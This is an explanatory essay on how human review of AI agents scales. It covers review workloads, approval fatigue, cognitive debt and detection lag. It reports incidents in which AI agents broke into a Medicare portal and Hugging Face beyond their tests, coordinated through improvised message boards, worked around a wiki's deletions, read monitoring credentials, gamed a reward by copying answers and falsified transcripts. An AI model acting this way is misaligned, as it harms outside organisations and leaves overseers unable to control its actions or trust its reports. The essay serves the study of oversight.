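A human reviewer may not need to outthink an AI to supervise it. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that people focus too much on actions that humans could never understand. He thinks the more central case is an AI that takes many actions, each of which people could understand given enough time. The team supervising the AI then has to decide how much human time to spend on each action, which limits how subtle a fault it can catch.

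On this view, assistance is useful because it reduces the time people need to achieve a given quality of oversight. To see how this changes the limit, suppose five reviewers each have six hours a day, or 1,800 minutes in total, and their results depend on how long they spend on each action.

| Time per action | Serious faults caught unaided | Serious faults caught with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 30% | 60% |
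| 10 minutes | 60% | 85% |
| 30 minutes | 85% | 92% |

If the team's standard is to catch 85 percent of serious faults, it can review 60 actions a day unaided and 180 with help, so the help triples its capacity. If its agents take 600 actions a day, reviewers have only 3 minutes for each and catch 60 percent of serious faults. Meeting the 85 percent standard would then take 100 hours of review a day, or about 17 reviewers. If the standard were 95 percent, none of the review times in the table would be long enough.

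The team could also spend its time unevenly. Suppose an AI screens all 600 actions and sends the 60 most suspicious to reviewers, who spend 30 minutes on each. If those 60 contain 90 percent of the serious faults and reviewers catch 92 percent of those, they catch about 83 percent of the total. That almost meets the standard with the original staff. But it depends on the screen recognising suspicious actions, which is hardest when the supervised AI is trying to deceive its reviewers.

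Shlegeris distinguishes throughput, the amount of review a team can do, from latency, the wait for each result. A team may be able to review everything but still catch a harmful payment too late to stop it. If agents have to wait for approval instead, they become less efficient.

A commenter on the post asked what it means to understand a single action. If an AI solving a maze turns left, the turn can be understood only as part of a route. The reply used the example of a code change, where a reviewer can look at the change's purpose, the tests and the agent's whole record of work. This answer makes sense if each change has a clear purpose and boundary, but it is less convincing for faults that arise between changes, such as the clash over the format of customer numbers.

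Shlegeris expects the budget to matter most for early powerful systems that aren't much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that such a system could take a dangerous action that a project couldn't understand even if it spent its entire budget trying, though he accepts that sufficiently subtle actions would exceed any budget. A co-author of the work on doubly-efficient debate, also commenting on the post, calls that method the purest case of the budget problem. Obfuscated arguments are different because extra hours may not help anyone find the flaw.

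### How long can a system run between checks?

A team with limited time also needs to decide when to step in. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives a formula for how long an AI system can work before its quality falls below a required level:

time = (best achievable quality − required quality − complexity cost) / drift

Best achievable quality is the highest share of correct results the system can deliver with its current agents and reviewers. The complexity cost is the quality lost because the system's path through its work is hard to predict. Azevedo measures this unpredictability in bits. A choice between two equally likely routes or tools adds one bit. Drift is the rate at which quality falls as conditions change.

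He applies the formula to a software workflow in which one AI writes code, another reviews it, three checks run in parallel, and a final step decides whether to merge it. The best achievable quality is 0.86 and the required quality is 0.75. The workflow has 2.3 bits of complexity, and each bit lowers quality by about 0.02, or 0.046 in total. This leaves quality 0.064 above the requirement. Quality then drifts down by 0.012 per unit of time, so someone must intervene after about 5.3 units (0.064/0.012).

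Two more evenly balanced choices would cut the margin to 0.024 and the time to 2 units. At 5.5 bits, the margin would be zero, so the team could not leave the system alone at all. The model therefore has a ceiling on complexity, but this ceiling is based on the average share of correct results and does not account for how serious the errors are.

Review capacity can also set a limit. Suppose an agent is right 55 percent of the time and reviewers correct 65 percent of the errors in the work they check. For 80 percent of the final results to be correct, they must check at least 85 percent of the work. If they check everything, about 84 percent of the results will be correct, and hiring more reviewers of the same quality won't raise that figure.

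Good review can also hide a decline in the agent. In the software workflow, the success rate is 62 percent before review and 90 percent after corrections. If the rate before review fell to 50 percent and reviewers still fixed the same share of failures, the corrected rate would fall only to about 87 percent. A manager who saw only the corrected results might miss most of the decline. Azevedo therefore recommends recording quality both before and after correction, and using the uncorrected figure to decide how much freedom to give an agent.

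The evidence for the model is mostly synthetic. The software workflow is a reconstruction that Azevedo calls "semi-real", and the other tests compare his formulas with a simulator built on the same assumptions. Even in those tests, the formula overestimated the time before intervention by about 20 percent, so a team that relied on it would step in too late. The simulated agents don't learn to evade their reviewers, and the reviewers catch the same share of errors regardless of their workload.

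## Does human review keep up when AI does more of the work?

The share of errors that reviewers catch probably depends on their workload. They may read less carefully when there is more to read, or when the last few hundred items were fine. They may also lose their checking skills once AI does the work that taught them those skills. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the combined effect "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before any particular failure gets through. Most of the data come from software development, where version-control systems record who reviewed each change and what they wrote about it.

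### Twice as many changes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, more than double the 21.2 of early 2025. The company attributed about 90 percent of them to AI.

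Across the company, the number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled. The table shows how this affected review, based on the paper's approximate percentages and an early volume set at 100 changes.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed the change and commented | 39 | 65 |
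| A person approved the change without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed the change | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two thirds more changes than before, but the total number of changes grew much faster, and the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. This fits the growth-ratio argument, at least in one company. The table also understates how much more there was to read, because the median change grew from 35 lines to 61.

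The typical reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout the period, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Those approvals don't prove carelessness, because the reviewer may have read the change closely and found nothing wrong, or an AI reviewer may already have raised the obvious points. AI reviewers looked at about 84 percent of changes by the end of the period, up from about 19 percent.

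It is less certain how much of the extra output AI caused. The main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is a 1.46-fold rise. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects that were not statistically significant. This uncertainty matters less for supervision, because someone had to review the extra changes whatever caused them.

### Why didn't more changes go wrong?

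If weaker review had let many more faults through, engineers should have had to undo more changes, but the share of pull requests that reverse an earlier one fell slightly. The share that engineers merged stayed fairly steady, slipping from 91 to 85 percent. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to follow up with a bug fix than with a new feature. The paper also cites a controlled experiment by other researchers in which developers had no more trouble extending code that AI had helped to write.

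The steady revert rate is evidence against the worry because many faults in a commercial product show up quickly. Customers complain or a page stops loading, and the easiest fix is often to revert the latest change. If human reviewers had been the only thing stopping large numbers of these faults, the company would probably have noticed their absence within ten months, so some of the human review it gave up may have added little.

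However, engineers revert a change only if they notice the fault and decide that undoing the change is the best fix. In a growing company, the revert rate can also understate a rise in faults that take months to surface. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes a month, and 1 percent contain a fault that engineers discover and revert six months later. The team then reverts 10 changes a month, for a revert rate of 1 percent. Now suppose the fault rate doubles to 2 percent, and the number of changes merged each month also doubles over the next six months. The team then reverts 20 old changes in a month when it merges 2,000 new ones, so the revert rate is still 1 percent and won't show the increase until growth slows.

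He and colleagues acknowledge that growth dilutes the revert rate and that their measures miss incidents and declining maintainability. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out slower harm.

### Review in open-source projects

The company gave its developers AI tools without spending limits, so it may not be typical. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. To treat old and new changes alike, they counted only reviews and comments that people made within eight weeks of a change being submitted.

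In both periods, people reviewed about 80 percent of merged changes in which the researchers detected no AI use. The rate was typically about 8 points lower for changes with detected AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted projects by their number of contributors. The rate was lower still for accounts that use automation to submit very large numbers of changes, falling from about half in early 2024 to below 30 percent by 2026. Among projects active throughout the study, it fell less, to about 40 percent.

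Comments fell more sharply than reviews. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 46 percent as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on changes without detected AI, and 36 percent as many on changes with detected AI. Much of this may reflect the growing amount of code, because the median regular contributor submitted 183 percent more. With 2.83 times as much code and 46 percent as many comments per line, the total number of comments would have risen by about 30 percent. This estimate is rough because the two numbers cover different groups of people, but it resembles what happened at the company, with reviewers doing somewhat more in total while covering a smaller share of the code.

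The group without detected AI surely contains a good deal of AI-written code, because many tools leave no trace. The researchers searched for traces such as an agent's signature on a change or a branch name that a particular tool creates, and found them in 17 percent of pull requests by mid-2026. Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention, because clean code needs fewer comments.

Other studies suggest that people don't approve AI-written code without checking it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it examined drew more comments on average than those written by people, although reviewers merged them faster. At the company that doubled its output, AI-written changes drew about 9 percent more comments than other changes of similar size by the same author, and took about 20 percent longer to go from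 first review to merging. Perhaps reviewers give AI-written code at least as much attention as other code when they review it, but there is too much for them to review all of it.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. Among these changes, those from people with little ownership of the code, who probably knew it least, received less scrutiny than those from core members. The pattern was reversed for changes people wrote alone. About two thirds of the changes made with AI came from people who did not own the code.

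### The AI companies' own code

The companies that build the most capable AI systems rely on AI even more heavily than these projects appear to. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75 percent or more of their new code. Anthropic also reports that its AI model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work.

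Neither number measures supervision. A company in which AI writes 75 percent of the code could have people read all of it or none. Google says its engineers approve the AI-written code, but they may do so after an hour's study or a glance. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can meet Anthropic's definition without understanding the result, and that no leading AI company publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what their agents produce.

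Comments from employees at AI companies show some signs of strain. One person at Anthropic described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier, but now had to ask another copy of the model to read it. These are individual impressions and may not describe the teams working on the most sensitive systems.

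### What developers check

The review records don't show what a developer does before clicking "approve". Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about this in July and August 2025. Most put their effort in before the agent started, when they wrote standing instructions, agreed on a plan with the agent and broke the job into small pieces, and after it finished, when they reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent while it worked.

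To review faster, the developers relied on four shortcuts:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything that looked odd.
- They trusted the agent when the subject was new to them.

Trusting the agent on a new subject is the most worrying of these, because people then do the least checking on the subjects they know least about. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." A log would record this as a complete human review, although the developer had little ability to spot a subtle mistake. Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when their answers matched. Matching answers are weaker reassurance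 than they seem, because Sonnet and Gemini often got the same questions wrong.

Some developers were much stricter. One read and approved every line of code that was part of a larger system, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how it worked. The same people might let an agent "run wild" on a prototype that only had to work in a demonstration. Developers have too little attention to check everything closely, so it is sensible to spend it where the stakes are higher, and Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations. They also report that an agent asked to fix one problem may change other parts of the code, so the developer has to read everything again. A count of reviews would not show this extra work.

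Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and they mostly gave agents small tasks that were easy to check afterwards. Interviews also can't show how many faults the shortcuts let through. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study that comes closer to measuring this, in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of seeking evidence that would have exposed the particular fault.

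### When more oversight is worse

Many agents pause before a risky action and ask a person for permission. If the requests come too often, people stop paying attention to what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this approval fatigue. Asking people to approve more actions could therefore make a system less safe.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a human reviewer who becomes less reliable after too many decisions. An automatic guard scores 125 actions by a coding agent for risk, allows those below a threshold, and sends the rest to the reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until reaching a set capacity, and then each further decision lowers the chance of catching one by 2 percentage points, down to a minimum of 20 percent. With a capacity of 25 decisions, for example, that chance is 60 percent at the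 45th decision and 20 percent from the 65th onwards.

| Decisions before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A guard that sends the reviewer too few actions lets dangerous ones through unreviewed, but sending too many tires the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive. Sending about two thirds to three quarters of the actions was safest in each case. A reviewer with more capacity also did far better, which suggests that adding reviewers or shortening shifts could help as much as adjusting the guard.

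The simulation involved no real people. Turan states that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and calls for a study that measures how fast people's attention declines. The result also depends on dangerous and harmless actions arriving in a mixed order. If the reviewer could check the riskiest actions first, adding harmless ones at the end of the queue would not affect the earlier decisions, so more review could do no harm. A team can sort actions this way when it checks finished work at the end of the day, but this is much harder when twenty agents are waiting for permission to continue.

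### Paying people to look for rare faults

Even a rested reviewer needs a reason to look carefully when almost everything is correct. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that this reason becomes more expensive to provide as AI improves, according to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. They call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox.

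In a simplified example, suppose checking an item takes effort worth $5 to the reviewer and always reveals any error. The company can't see whether the reviewer checked, so it pays a bonus whenever the final result is correct. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, a reviewer who never checks still gets the bonus nine times in ten. Checking raises the chance of a bonus by only 10 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $50 to make the effort worthwhile. If the AI is wrong one time in a thousand, the bonus must be at least $5,000, and the company has to pay it on every correct item.

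The company could pay only for errors that the reviewer finds. The average cost would then stay at $5 an item, but reviewers would review a thousand items, on average, between payments. They would also have a reason to report harmless oddities as errors. Bastani and Cachon expect that some organisations will hold back from using better AI, or will drop human oversight and accept occasional failures. Some may prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

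People also have reasons besides money to check. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Paying people doesn't always work, either. Recchia and colleagues offered a $15 bonus for each right answer, but people still grew more confident in wrong ones. Bastani and Cachon's argument probably applies best to large pools of reviewers who do repetitive checks and have little personal stake in the result.

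A company can also arrange the work so that faults are more common among the items people see. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction. The best policy in the study let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. Almost all the benefit came from dividing the cases this way, and showing people the prediction added very little. Bastani and Cachon similarly recommend AI whose weak areas are predictable, because people then know where to look. But dividing cases by the AI's confidence works only if that confidence is informative, and in Xu and colleagues' deception tests it was no better than chance.

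### Losing the ability to check

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As Mitchell and colleagues restate it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on, so they are least prepared when the system fails and they have to take over. The problem is worst with the most reliable systems, because their operators get the least practice.

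Shen and Tamkin's experiments provide the most direct evidence that this could happen with coding agents. Developers who learned a programming library with AI were worse at reading and debugging code and, according to Bodkin and colleagues, were not significantly faster on average. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), which found that people who wrote essays with AI remembered less of them and felt less ownership of them.

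Failing to learn a new library is different from losing a skill, so an organisation might keep its experienced reviewers for years and run into trouble only when they retire, if nobody who learned the job with AI can replace them. Trouble may start sooner when experts work in unfamiliar areas. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experts rely on AI too much in such areas, as the developer who reviewed Go did.

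In the experiments, AI use impaired people's ability to read and debug code, and supervisors need both skills to find faults in code someone else wrote. This weakens the argument that supervisors need different skills from the people who used to do the work, just as most programmers no longer need assembly language. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect developers to become more like managers, whose main skills are design and critique. The argument would be more convincing if AI use had affected only the ability to write code.

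Mitchell and colleagues warn that poor oversight could also reinforce itself, because developers commonly train AI models on people's feedback. If tired reviewers approve work with hidden faults and the developer treats those approvals as signs of good work, the next model may learn to produce more of these faults.

### Cognitive debt

A team can lose its understanding of a particular system even if all its members remain good programmers. Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist, calls this cognitive debt. The name comes from technical debt, the shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. A team with cognitive debt may have tidy code but no longer know what the program is supposed to do, why it works as it does or how to change it safely.

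Storey's main example, which Willison (2026) quotes in *How Generative and Agentic AI Shift Concern from Technical Debt*, is a team of students she coached. By the seventh or eighth week, they could not make even simple changes without breaking something else. They blamed messy code. When Storey talked it through with them, she found that nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to fit together. Willison, a programmer, had a similar experience when he asked agents to add whole features to his projects and did not review the code. The features worked surprisingly well, but each one made the project harder to reason about, until he could no longer decide with confidence what to do next.

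This kind of debt is hard to see from outside. The team silently loses its shared theory of the program, usually without failed builds or bugs after release, as Storey (2026) explains in *cognitive debt*. The company that doubled its output could therefore have accumulated a lot of this debt while its revert rate stayed flat. One way to find out would be a comprehension audit, in which the people responsible for the system explain it.

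The evidence so far is mostly anecdotal. Storey reports in *Cognitive debt* that practitioners confirmed the problem was significant for them, but nobody seems to have measured how fast it grows or whether AI makes it worse than ordinary staff turnover does. Student teams lost track of their projects before AI, too. In *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, Haldar calls the idea "a lament" and aims to offer an alternative to the view that understanding is the new bottleneck. Large companies have long depended on software that no single person understands, but in most of them somebody understood each part when they wrote it, and colleagues could ask that person questions. When one agent writes a part and another approves it, no person may ever have understood it.

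### How AI can add review capacity

AI can also help people keep up with the extra work, because an AI reviewer doesn't get bored and can read every change as soon as it arrives. At the company that doubled its output, four out of five changes had no AI review at the start, and about one in nine had no human review. Wider AI coverage may be one reason the revert rate stayed flat. But He and colleagues did not measure how many faults the AI reviewers found, and they note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate such tools.

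Code review is also meant to spread knowledge of the code among colleagues, not just to find faults. If an AI reviewer replaces a person, one fewer person has read the change, even if the AI catches every bug that person would have caught. Quality could therefore hold steady while the team's cognitive debt grows. A team might avoid this by using the AI's first pass to choose which changes people should study in depth. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues asks an agent to diagram how data flows through a large change, then checks that the important parts connect properly. In *cognitive debt revisited*, Storey (2026) also thinks that deliberate use of AI may make a team's thinking more visible.

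Automated tests add capacity because a team can run them after every change with little effort. The company's developers did not neglect tests as their output grew, since maintenance work, which includes tests and documentation, grew about as fast. One developer argued in an interview that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the code as a black box and let AI rewrite it freely. That would be a large gain, since tests are usually easier to understand than the code they check. But people would have to think of every behaviour that matters, and an agent that misunderstands a request may repeat the mistake in the test it writes.

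At this company, most of the time AI saved seems to have gone into producing more rather than checking. Developers also worked about one extra day a month. Output rose proportionally most among managers, who had previously written little code and might have been well placed to review other people's.

Measured gains in review capacity are rare. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports one, using a method called READY that calculates how much human review a system needs to reach a reliability target. Two AI systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy when they worked alone, but to reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of the work with one and 29.6 percent with the other. The same staff could therefore oversee about a third more work with the second system. A target of 76 percent is far too low for serious faults, and the saving might be smaller at a target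 high enough that people have to review almost everything.

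## Why are failures in complex systems found late?

A fault that gets past reviewers stays in a system until something else exposes it, which can take minutes or years. Detection lag is the time between the start of a failure and its discovery by someone able to act. It says a good deal about how well people supervise a system, but news reports tend to run together four different delays:

- the time until someone notices that something is wrong
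- the time until someone identifies the cause
- the time until the people affected hear about it
- the time until the public knows

Only the time taken to notice a failure and identify its cause measures supervision directly. A company that finds a fault within an hour and hides it for a year has supervised its system well, even though it behaved badly. Slow disclosure can still weaken other people's supervision, because they can't fix a problem they haven't been told about.

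### Twelve weeks to an email

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the agent was researching public medical spending, and the incident could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

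The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from the first access on 18 June to OpenAI's message on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, reports that OpenAI learned of the access in August and that its security team had documented it by 12 August. OpenAI therefore took six to eight weeks to notice the access and another four to six to tell the government.

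More time passed in Australia, where the email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and nobody acted on it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. The public heard after about two weeks, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke to reporters in New York.

The government's systems had not detected the access, and Albanese said an investigation would examine why. OpenAI found it through a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. The company had presumably held the relevant records since June, so the delay in noticing was mostly time in which nobody had examined them. OpenAI probably identified the cause soon after noticing the access, because the records were those of the agent responsible.

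### Noticing without understanding

In an attack that ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in what it thought was an isolated environment. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the discovery to an automated system that uses AI to separate real warnings from everyday noise. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose agents they were.

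The *Incident Technical Report* by OpenAI describes how the company found out about the incident. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network, which at first seemed unconnected. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, so the two companies realised they might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July.

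| Time since the break-in began | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Someone noticed | 6–8 weeks | At most 5 days |
| Someone identified the cause | 6–8 weeks | 9 days |
| OpenAI told those affected | 12 weeks | 9 days |
| The public knew of the break-in | 14 weeks | 5 days |
| The public knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible | 14 weeks | 10 days |

The Hugging Face column looks much better, but it measures time from the attack. By then, OpenAI's agents had been misbehaving for two months, and people at the company had seen some of it. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note for other agents in a shared software store. Others replied, and the store became an improvised message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents accessing the internet without permission.

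On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the message board and the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders followed up another alert and found evidence that someone had taken administrator-level control of the store. They took it offline, made repairs and let the tests resume on 7 July. By the next day, the agents were back on the internet. The leaders responsible for incident detection and response had not understood the significance of the message board.

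The detection lag could be counted as two weeks, from the first note until someone saw the board, or as ten, until OpenAI understood that its agents were attacking other companies. The on-call staff in June had the information and could have stopped the test, so the problem was that they didn't understand what they were seeing. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

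Even on 19 July, when the monitoring tool raised a prompt alert at 12:03, responders did not begin shutting down the tests until 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

### Cases with fewer dates

Other developers have reported similar failures in less detail. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had hacked real systems during testing. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) dates Anthropic's disclosure to 30 July and the earliest breach to April, so that breach took three to four months to become public. Anthropic's staff could have noticed it at any time in that period, so this is only an upper limit on the time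 to detection, which is the delay that matters most for supervision. The timing of the disclosures suggests that the attack on Hugging Face may have prompted other companies to check their own records.

In another case, the people who noticed the failure couldn't end it because they had no way to switch off the agents. Fortune (2026) describes a German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others. The activity later stopped abruptly after visitors with apparent links to OpenAI came to the site, which outside researchers took as a sign that the company had found out.

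### How faults stay hidden

Some faults, like the closed valves at Three Mile Island, have no effect until several conditions combine. The attack on Hugging Face also arose from several conditions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, which led them to look for ways to cheat. The agents also shared a software store, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them at once, some with enough budget to run for days. Testing one agent on an impossible task might have revealed an attempt to cheat, but could not have revealed hundreds of agents dividing up the work.

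If a fault does damage only when three independent conditions occur on the same day, and each occurs on one day in ten, they will coincide about once in 1,000 days, or 2.7 years. A company that runs a hundred copies of the system should see the failure within about ten days. Heavier use can therefore reveal dormant faults sooner, but it also leads to more damage if all the copies fail in the same way.

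Other faults produce output that looks normal. In one OpenAI training run that Axios describes, an agent had to recreate a program. It broke into the original, copied the answer and received a reward for success. Anyone who checked only the answer would have found it correct. This is one reason Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch agents' errors. They also cite evidence that agents' own reports can conceal failures. Full transcripts may be unreliable too. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7 percent of the agent transcripts they studied contained entries the agents had deliberately falsified, although all the examples they found were small experiments and easy to spot.

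Records can also be too large to read. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If each were only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, the set would total nearly a billion words. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, but one person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 8,000 working days to finish the set.

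The investigators used AI agents to do most of the reading, which cost about $400,000. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself too much to check. The investigators caught some of the agents' mistakes only after some time, and they expect that others remain. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. Still, they judge that they could not have done the work in the time they had without AI.

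Hugging Face had better results on a smaller scale. AI agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to a model it could run on its own computers. A team without such a model would have lost its AI help while trying to identify the cause.

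Finally, a check may rest on the same assumption as the fault it is meant to catch. The on-call staff who saw suspicious activity in June knew that it came from a test of hacking skills. They may have taken the hacking as a sign that the test was working, and assumed that it would stay contained. More alerts of the same kind might not have changed their minds, but checking whether any agent had contacted systems outside the test could have, because that check didn't depend on the assumption.

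*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives an example from safety testing. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind argued in its safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because that would take both exceptional stealth and awareness of its situation, and the model fell short in DeepMind's tests. The external reviewers replied that severe harm does not require exceptional stealth, because one bad change that passes ordinary checks can be enough. Tests of stealth can't reveal a danger that doesn't depend on it, however careful they are.

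### A model of discovery time

A simple model shows how the amount of output and the quality of review affect the delay. Suppose a system contains one fault, in one place. Each week, reviewers examine a random 5 percent of the system's output, and if they look at the part with the fault, they spot it half the time. The chance of finding it in any week is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, and the expected time to discovery is

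1 / (share reviewed × chance of spotting) = 1 / 0.025 = 40 weeks

Now suppose AI helps the team produce four times as much while review hours stay the same. The reviewers cover only 1.25 percent of the output each week, and the expected time to find the fault rises to 160 weeks. If AI also doubles the chance of spotting the fault, the expected time falls to 80 weeks, still twice the original delay.

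| | Share reviewed each week | Chance of spotting the fault | Expected weeks to discovery | Chance it is still hidden after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 5% | 50% | 40 | 27% |
| Four times the output | 1.25% | 50% | 160 | 72% |
| Four times the output, with AI help | 1.25% | 100% | 80 | 52% |

In the last row, the reviewers never miss a fault they look at, so getting better at spotting faults can't shorten the delay further. To get back to 40 weeks, they would also have to cover twice as much each week. AI could help with that too. An AI reviewer that read all the output every week but spotted the fault only one time in ten would find it in 10 weeks on average, faster than the original team.

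These results assume that the reviewers pick a fresh random sample each week, so they may read some parts repeatedly and others not at all. If they read the system in order instead, the original team takes 20 weeks to read everything and needs two passes on average to find the fault. The expected time is then 30.5 weeks for the original system, 120.5 with four times the output, and 40.5 when AI help is added. Reading in order makes the help much more valuable, because a reviewer with AI help never misses the fault and so needs only one pass.

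The model also depends on the fault staying in one place as the output grows, but some faults repeat. If an agent makes the same mistake in 1 percent of its work, a reviewer who reads 50 items a week will see it just as often whether the agent produces 1,000 items or 4,000. The extra volume doesn't delay discovery, though four times as many faulty items are released before anyone notices. The model therefore fits a single flaw in a large program better than a mistake repeated throughout an agent's work.

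Users, outages and attackers can also expose faults without any review. The model doesn't include these routes, so it probably overstates how long it takes to find faults that cause obvious problems.

The most doubtful assumption is that each look at the fault is an independent chance to spot it. A reviewer who misses a fault because of a mistaken belief about the system will probably miss it again next week. Similarly, if the AI reviewer that reads everything spots one fault in ten because it recognises only one kind in ten, rereading the output will not reveal the other nine.

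### Failures without AI agents

Even before AI agents existed, software flaws often took a long time to find. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos et al., 2022) estimated that security flaws in large open-source projects last about four years on average before developers fix them. The average ranged from about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, to about seven in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the internet. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, as they would if each flaw had the same chance of being found every week. For an average lifetime of four years, that chance is about 0.5 percent.

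Unlike the delays in the AI cases, these lifetimes start when a programmer writes the flaw, which may do no harm until an attacker finds it. The agents in the Hugging Face attack exploited previously unreported flaws that could have been in the software for years. The same incident can therefore involve a flaw that stayed hidden for years and a break-in that was discovered within days. AI tools that find old flaws shorten the time those flaws stay hidden, which may prevent the break-in.

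Other failures are obvious immediately but still cause damage. The external reviewers of DeepMind's safety case use two examples to show that severe harm does not require stealth. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in the United Kingdom alone were $2 billion or more.

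People quickly noticed that millions of computers had crashed, but the update had reached those machines before anyone could withdraw it. The ceiling is defined to count only faults that people catch before harm, so both companies failed to supervise these changes despite very short detection lags. A detection lag is informative only when compared with the time a fault takes to do damage. An hour's delay is excellent for a slow data leak, but too long for a trading program that can ruin a firm in 45 minutes.

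### Are the AI failures slower to come to light?

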